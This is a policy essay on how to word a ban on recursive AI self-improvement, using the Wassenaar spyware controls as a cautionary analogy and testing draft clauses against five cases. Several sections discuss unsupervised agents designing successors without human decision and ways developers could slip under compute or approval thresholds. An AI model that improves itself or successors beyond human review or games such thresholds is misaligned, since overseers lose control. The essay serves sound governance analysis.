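Safety testing is another borderline activity. To find out whether a model can do AI research alone, an evaluator has to let it try. The evaluator aims to measure the ability, not to enable it, so the offence probably does not apply. But a good evaluator also builds tools that bring out the model's full ability, and the clause that creates the offence does not exempt testing. Malware sandboxes raised a similar problem under the 2013 Wassenaar text.

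### The results

In the table, "yes" means the proposal would ban or pause the work. For the Monitoring Act, it means the Act would measure the work. "Undecided" means the published wording supports more than one answer.

| Case | Khanna's bill | Sanders and Casar's bill | British draft | Monitoring Act | Civil society statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's search | No | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
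| Architecture search | Probably not | Undecided: is the model "advanced"? | Undecided: what counts as approval? | Probably not | Undecided |
| Coding assistant | Probably not | Undecided: is the model "advanced"? | Probably not | Undecided | Undecided |
| Approved data | Undecided: is a successor the "self"? | Probably yes, under the pause | Undecided: not automated research, but perhaps a dangerous skill | Probably yes | Undecided |
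| Unsupervised agents | Probably yes | Probably yes, under the pause | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |

These proposals therefore give little reason to fear that a ban would make every machine-learning student an offender. Their effect on companies is less certain. A company cannot reliably tell from most of the published wording whether its architecture search would be lawful, and a frontier developer cannot tell whether having a human sign off on each batch of data would be enough to comply.

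Sponsors may resolve some of the undecided entries when they publish or amend their texts. A bill can define "advanced AI development" in a sentence, for instance by setting a limit on the computing power used for training. The meaning of "approval" will be harder to settle, because the British draft leaves it open despite having a careful definition.

### How much of the work AI does

A legislator might try to avoid these questions by prohibiting AI development once AI systems do more than a set share of the work, say 80 percent. The Wassenaar list already uses numerical thresholds for computer speed, and companies already collect some of the data needed to measure AI's share of the work.

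If such a limit counted code, the leading companies might exceed it immediately. The Miami Herald reports that AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and people review it. Anthropic says, in a text on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company published these figures to show that AI is already accelerating AI development.

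But the share of code that AI writes does not show who makes the decisions. An AI assistant may write every line of a program that an engineer has specified in detail. An AI agent may also choose the next experiment and leave a person to type the ten lines of code that start it. The cases of the approved data and the unsupervised agents could involve the same share of AI work, and the student's search program does 100 percent of the tuning.

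Nor does the share show how much faster research has become. If the work that AI speeds up used to take a fraction *p* of a project's time, and AI makes that work *s* times as fast, then the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose writing code used to take 30 percent of a project's time, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole project then runs about 1.36 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would run only about 1.43 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results. AI may also increase the amount of code without increasing the amount that is useful.

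A single measurement also cannot show whether each gain is speeding up the next. Suppose two companies each took 12 months to build one model and nine months to build the next, with AI writing 80 percent of the code at both. An inspector who visited after the second model would find the same share and the same speed at both companies. But at one, every later model also takes nine months, while at the other, each new model cuts the time for the following one by a quarter, to just under seven months, then about five. If that could continue indefinitely, all the later models would arrive within four years of the start, since 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, though in reality limits such as the supply of chips would slow the process.

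A test based on AI's share of the work would also be easy to manipulate. A company could have employees retype or lightly edit AI-written code, or count any code that a person had looked at as human work. It could also add a large amount of unrelated human labour to the total.

The Monitoring Act would give officials better measurements. Federal evaluators could ask companies for figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review, and for the methods behind those estimates. Knowing the methods would help expose the creative counting just described. The bill would also make sure that official tests of new models directly measure how well the models can do AI research on their own.

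These measures come closer to capturing the difference between the approved data and the unsupervised agents, and if they were repeated over several years, they might show whether each gain was speeding up the next. They would still depend on what a company counts as "review". The authority to request figures is also part of the bill's provisions on testing agreements between government and industry, and Whitesides describes its benefits as arising "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators". A company without such an agreement might not have to supply any figures.

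### Where routine development ends

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to find a better dividing line through a research project on recursive self-improvement, which it started with an initial grant of $875,000. The institute acknowledged in its announcement that there are "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improving behaviour should lead to closer monitoring. The project is meant to identify risk thresholds that officials and companies can act on, and to develop procedures for escalating a response.

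Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, has taken up the distinction between routine AI development and true recursive self-improvement in the first article of a series. Jackson also asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. This framing is promising because the same model can be part of a routine project or a self-improving one. The difference depends on how a company connects the model to its training systems, what the model may change, and when a person has to decide. An inspector could check many of these facts without settling what counts as the "self" in self-improvement.

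The Institute for Security and Technology's description of its project, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, refers to monitoring "systems that can modify their own behavior". That wording covers an email filter that learns from messages its user marks as spam, but it might not cover the unsupervised agents, because they modify only their successor.

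## Which lessons carry over to a ban on AI self-improvement, and which do not?

The Wassenaar case gives drafters good reason to define the dangerous process rather than the techniques it shares with ordinary work, and to include research exemptions from the first draft. It is a weaker guide to how broad a ban should be, because frontier AI development needs large amounts of computing power, which governments can measure, and because a gap in the ban might have far worse consequences than a gap in the spyware controls.

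Congress may have to choose a definition soon. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Greg Casar called in November 2026 for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. He thought it might win some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his broader bill with Bernie Sanders.

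### The argument by analogy

Dave Aitel, whose company sold the testing tool Canvas, argued in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that AI, like security software before it, does not suit the usual methods of export control. Other writers have used the Wassenaar Arrangement as a model for AI governance, but they focused on the institution rather than its definitions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the Arrangement has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a possible starting point that would have to become much stronger.

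Applied to self-improvement, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Wassenaar members wanted to restrain an activity that shares its techniques with ordinary security work.
2. They defined it mainly by technique, so their wording also covered ordinary work.
3. AI self-improvement shares its techniques with ordinary machine learning.
4. A ban that defines self-improvement by technique will therefore probably cover ordinary machine learning.

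Step 2 needs some qualification, because officials could have settled several disputes by reading the text narrowly, and much of the American anger concerned terms that the US government had added. But no reading could have excluded commercial penetration-testing tools. Step 3 is well supported. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military AI, argues that AI systems contain no distinctive software or hardware that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing.

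The conclusion holds only for definitions based on technique. It leaves open whether another kind of definition would work and how much harm an overbroad ban would do.

### What should replace technique?

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, attributed the fault in the 2013 text to its attempt to describe a technical capability without reference to anyone's intent. The 2021 US licence exception partly fixed this by excluding exporters who have reason to expect unauthorised use.

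That repair would not work for AI self-improvement, because the danger does not depend on a bad motive. Both a reckless company and one that sincerely wants to cure diseases could lose control of a self-improving system. Self-improvement also has no equivalent of the device owner, whose permission separates a penetration test from a break-in. The definition has to rely on features of the process, such as who makes the decisions and whether each round of improvement helps the next.

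The word "self" does not capture these features. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that automated research is the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion", or runaway improvement in AI, and that agents that transform themselves have no natural role in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a loop that can run through many AI agents, people and automated tests. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that researchers also use "self-improvement" for something as harmless as a model revising its answer before giving it.

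### Clauses on tools and knowledge

The 2013 entries controlled tools and knowledge connected with intrusion software, but not the software itself, so any mistake in defining intrusion software also affected what counted as a controlled tool or controlled knowledge. Mistakes in defining self-improvement could spread in the same way if a ban also covered "software specially designed for automated AI research" or "technology for the development of" such research. Programs that schedule experiments or test models might then be illegal, and so might an unpublished paper on architecture search.

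Aitel's example is a January 2020 US rule on software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in geospatial images. Aitel found that three of the rule's four conditions describe almost any machine-learning project: giving the user a graphical interface, standardising the data and training the network. The rule is still fairly narrow because it applies only to geospatial images. A ban on self-improvement would have no such limit, since its subject is machine learning itself.

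The word "required" might help more here than it did in security. Existing export controls generally cover technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI on how these controls apply to AI, Kolja Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms mostly fail this test, even if the finished model is a controlled item, because they have so many other uses. The test would give less protection to knowledge of how to train agents for research, since companies also want that knowledge for their coding assistants.

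The full text of Sanders and Casar's bill has a similar problem, and goes further than their summary suggests. According to Reason, it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first of six such characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A coding assistant could therefore be illegal because of what it can do, even if an engineer uses it only to build a shopping app. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its reading of this clause seems sound.

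### Consultation before adoption

American officials consulted industry before the 2013 decision, but apparently not cybersecurity firms, and perhaps not on the final wording. The lesson for a ban on AI self-improvement is to show the actual text to people whose ordinary work it could affect, including university researchers, small companies that use AutoML, and evaluators who test frontier models.

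The Institute for Security and Technology plans to write its guidance on recursive self-improvement with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. This should expose wording that is accidentally too broad. It also gives frontier developers a say in their own limits, and they have less reason than a student or a small company to object to limits that only large firms can afford to comply with.

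Early consultation matters because definitions are hard to change later. In June 2015 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the definition of intrusion software might be "nonnegotiable" because the Wassenaar members had already agreed on it. The members later added exemptions but never changed the definition. An AI treaty that worked by consensus would also be hard to amend, because any member government could block a change. An ordinary statute is easier to amend, but Congress may not return to the subject for years.

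### Why American statutes need precise wording

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, gives another reason to get the wording right at the start. American courts usually accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). The handbook's introduction concludes that Congress must now settle important definitions itself.

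The Court left Congress free to give an agency express authority to define a term. But an agency could not rely on published answers to questions to fix a vague ban, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to do in 2015, because a judge might disagree with the answers.

In their handbook, Cavello and colleagues find that drafters repeatedly produce definitions of AI that are either easy to evade or broad enough to cover ordinary software. Other terms in a law, such as "developer" or "high-risk system", often do more than the definition of AI to determine whom the law affects. In the closing chapter, they suggest that some laws should regulate conduct or harm instead of defining AI. A ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so it cannot wait for harm to occur, but it can still regulate conduct.

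### Three draft clauses

The five cases used to test the current bills can also test possible wordings: a student's overnight search, a company's architecture search, a coding assistant, training data that people approve, and unsupervised agents. The simplest wording is a technique clause:

> No one may use software to choose or change the design, settings, training data or training code of an AI system.

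This covers all five cases, so the student would be breaking the ban. It may also miss some self-improvement. Some agents improve by rewriting the program around their model, including the tools and instructions it uses, and a company could argue that this changes neither the model's design nor its training.

A second draft keeps the technique clause and adds a list of exemptions:

> This prohibition does not apply to hyperparameter search, neural architecture search, or a coding assistant whose output a person reads before running it.

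The student, the company with the architecture search and the engineer are now exempt. But the ban still covers a hospital that uses a program to remove duplicate scans from its training data, because nobody thought to list that use. The Wassenaar note had the same fault when it exempted debuggers but not security products. A frontier developer could also claim the exemption for architecture search for its unsupervised agents, since part of their work is looking for better architectures.

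The third draft, a process clause, uses effect, scale and the absence of human decision:

> No one may run a process in which AI systems choose and adopt changes to the development of AI systems if:
> (a) the changes from one round are likely to make AI systems substantially better at finding further changes;
> (b) the process uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations in any 12 months, including experiments and the running of models; and
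> (c) no person with relevant expertise decides on each significant change before the AI systems adopt it.

| Case | Technique clause | With listed exemptions | Process clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's search | Banned | Exempt | Allowed: far too small, and does not feed further research |
| Architecture search | Banned | Exempt | Allowed for an ordinary product |
| Coding assistant | Banned | Exempt | Allowed: the engineer decides |
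| Approved data | Banned | Banned | Allowed, perhaps even if approval is a formality |
| Unsupervised agents | Banned | Banned, unless they pass as an architecture search | Banned above the computing limit |

### Nominal approval and divided work

The process clause handles routine work best, but each of its conditions has weaknesses.

Condition (c) depends on what counts as a decision. If agents propose 400 significant changes a day and one expert approves them all in an eight-hour shift, the expert has 72 seconds for each change and may have to rely on another AI system's summary.

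Clymer, Duan and colleagues considered this problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from universities, companies, civil society and government. An international group of scientists had proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues found that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". They recommend that developers fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. A drafter could build on this by requiring approvers to explain a random sample of their decisions to inspectors, which the expert with 400 changes would probably fail to do.

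Condition (b) gives companies a reason to divide the work. Five subsidiaries that each use 3 × 10²⁴ operations stay below the limit, although their total exceeds it by 50%. The law can count affiliated companies together, but this does not cover two independent companies that use each other's products to improve their models.

A company can also get more from the same amount of computing. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) studied thresholds that count only the operations used to train a model. They estimate that reusing an existing model can reduce the computing needed for a new one up to tenfold. A model that would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch might then take 5 × 10²⁴, half the limit in the process clause. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for such savings when applying a threshold.

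They also found that developers can replace training with inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. If a model uses 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference, it can usually match one that took about 100 times as much training. This matters for unsupervised agents, which may spend much of their computing on planning experiments and writing code. The process clause therefore counts inference, but the company must then record which of its models' work was AI research and which was answering customers.

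### Proving that each gain feeds the next

Condition (a) would be the hardest for a prosecutor to prove. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak improvement loops with human involvement are arguably already at work, but that fully autonomous ones might fizzle out quickly. If a weak loop is enough, condition (a) excludes little of what a frontier company does, and the clause relies almost entirely on (b) and (c). If the law requires a strong loop, it may be impossible to prove that one exists until it is well under way.

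The companies also control most of the evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had progressed as much in one year as they would have in about two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. It stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might have helped competitors.

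The 2025 workshop tried to define such effects directly. Under its Threshold One, AI agents automate most of a company's research if losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This avoids counting lines of code, but no company will run the experiment to test it. Threshold Two, which resembles the process clause, covers agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. The workshop proposed no specific metric for it, and Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are useful for planning but too speculative to be elements of a crime.

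A technical test might be easier to apply. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) observes that in AutoML, the component that revises the learning procedure stays the same. A law could therefore apply only when that component also changes, which would exempt a student who runs a fixed search program overnight. But the same paper mentions an architecture search whose controller learns from the scores of the designs it has tried, so a court would have to decide whether that controller had "changed". A developer could also try to avoid the test by keeping its agents fixed while they built a successor, then replacing them all at once.

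### An exemption for safety tests

Security researchers waited four years for the members to exempt vulnerability disclosure. The equivalent in AI is testing whether a model can do research alone, since a realistic test may need many agents, a great deal of computing and no human help. The process clause would ban it without an exemption such as this:

> The prohibition does not apply to a test of an AI system's research ability if the tester notifies the regulator beforehand, isolates the systems, and does not use the results to develop another system.

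The last condition is hard to enforce. Engineers who have watched the agents discover a better training method cannot forget it, and a developer could run repeated tests just to collect ideas. Limiting the exemption to independent evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent developers from testing their own models before anyone else has access to them.

### A ban is harsher than a licence

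An overly broad definition does more harm in a ban than in an export control. The maximum prison term is the same in American export law and in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, but an exporter who was unsure could apply for a licence and would very probably get it, while a permanent ban offers no licence. The bill would also impose a "corporate death penalty", and according to Reason its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. HP withdrew from a hacking contest because getting licences was too complicated, so these penalties would probably deter much more legitimate work.

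A licensing system can also set different rules for different kinds of work, whereas a ban draws a single line. The Chinese commentary *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (Huxiu, 2026) proposes five levels of regulation. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra rules. Automated optimisation towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses would face resource limits and compulsory outside tests, and systems that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The scheme would ban unsupervised development only at the fifth level, full recursive self-improvement.

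This makes a mistake about the boundary less serious, but the rule is still too broad. A student's hyperparameter search is automated optimisation towards a fixed goal, so a literal reading would require the student to isolate the computer and keep logs.

### Scale is measurable

The greatest advantage a ban would have over the intrusion software controls is that governments can measure computing. A short exploit fits on a sheet of paper, and no number separates dangerous spyware from a harmless test. Aitel regards numerical limits as the best practice in export control because they leave little room for interpretation. The EU's AI Act already uses one, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above that threshold at the end of 2024.

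Even a high-end graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would complete 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in a ten-hour night. The student would need almost three million nights to reach 10²⁵. A computing limit therefore protects small projects without requiring anyone to judge their purpose or technique.

The limit may not confine the law to a few frontier firms. If an advanced chip delivers 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 800 of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. Many companies and universities can buy or rent that many chips. A higher limit would exempt more of them, but would also let self-improving agents use more computation without exceeding it.

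Enforcing a ban on self-improvement would still be harder than counting chips. Brockmann notes that AI models and data almost always move electronically, so export authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to detect violations. Similarly, an inspector may be able to confirm that a data centre is busy, but not whether the AI agents running there are designing a successor model.

### Changing methods

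*Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes Wassenaar as built "for the hardware age". AI research methods can change considerably between Wassenaar's annual meetings, and even more in the eight years that the United States took to apply the intrusion-software controls. Lists of banned or exempt methods would therefore soon be out of date.

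The process clause should last longer because it does not mention any method. Its computing limit will still become outdated as developers learn to get better results with less computing power. The AI Act deals with this problem by letting the European Commission adjust the Act's computing threshold without new legislation. An American law could let an agency adjust the limit in the same way, while Congress kept control of the definition.

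### How much overbreadth is acceptable?

People who expect catastrophe from uncontrolled self-improvement may reasonably accept a ban that also covers some harmless work. When a gap in the spyware controls exposed particular people to surveillance, governments could still respond afterwards, but a gap in a ban on self-improvement might leave no one able to respond. If so, delaying thousands of harmless projects could matter little by comparison.

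Critics reply that a broad ban may never take effect. Suppose a broad ban, if passed and enforced, would reduce the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points, and a narrow ban by five. Ignoring the burden on harmless work, the broad ban is better only if it is more than five-eighths as likely as the narrow one to be passed and enforced. The disagreement is therefore about political feasibility as well as the size of the danger.

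Some evidence supports the critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. Yet he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because it "goes too far" (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Wassenaar controls lost likely allies in the same way, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups that favoured limits on spyware objected to the American draft. A broad rule can also weaken enforcement, because inspectors have to spend time on harmless projects and people stop taking the rule seriously.

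### Did companies use overbreadth to delay a justified control?

Another reading of the American dispute is that companies exaggerated a real drafting problem to avoid regulation. Their forecasts of thousands of licences look inflated compared with the European figures, and the argument about security research drew attention away from human rights for years.

But campaigners who wanted spyware controls agreed with the companies that the wording was too broad, and Commerce officials had their own doubts about the technology clause. Most of the opposition faded after the amendments, and the 2021 rule drew very few comments. If the companies had only wanted to avoid regulation, they would probably have kept fighting. The US government also caused some of the delay by being slow to apply the amended text.

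AI companies have a stronger motive to use the same tactic. Anthropic alone was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in the stock-market listing it planned for November 2026, according to Salvaggio. Legislators can test a company's objection by asking it for narrower wording that would still ban the unsupervised agents. In 2015 Anderson and five organisations proposed narrower wording for spyware within two months of the American draft.
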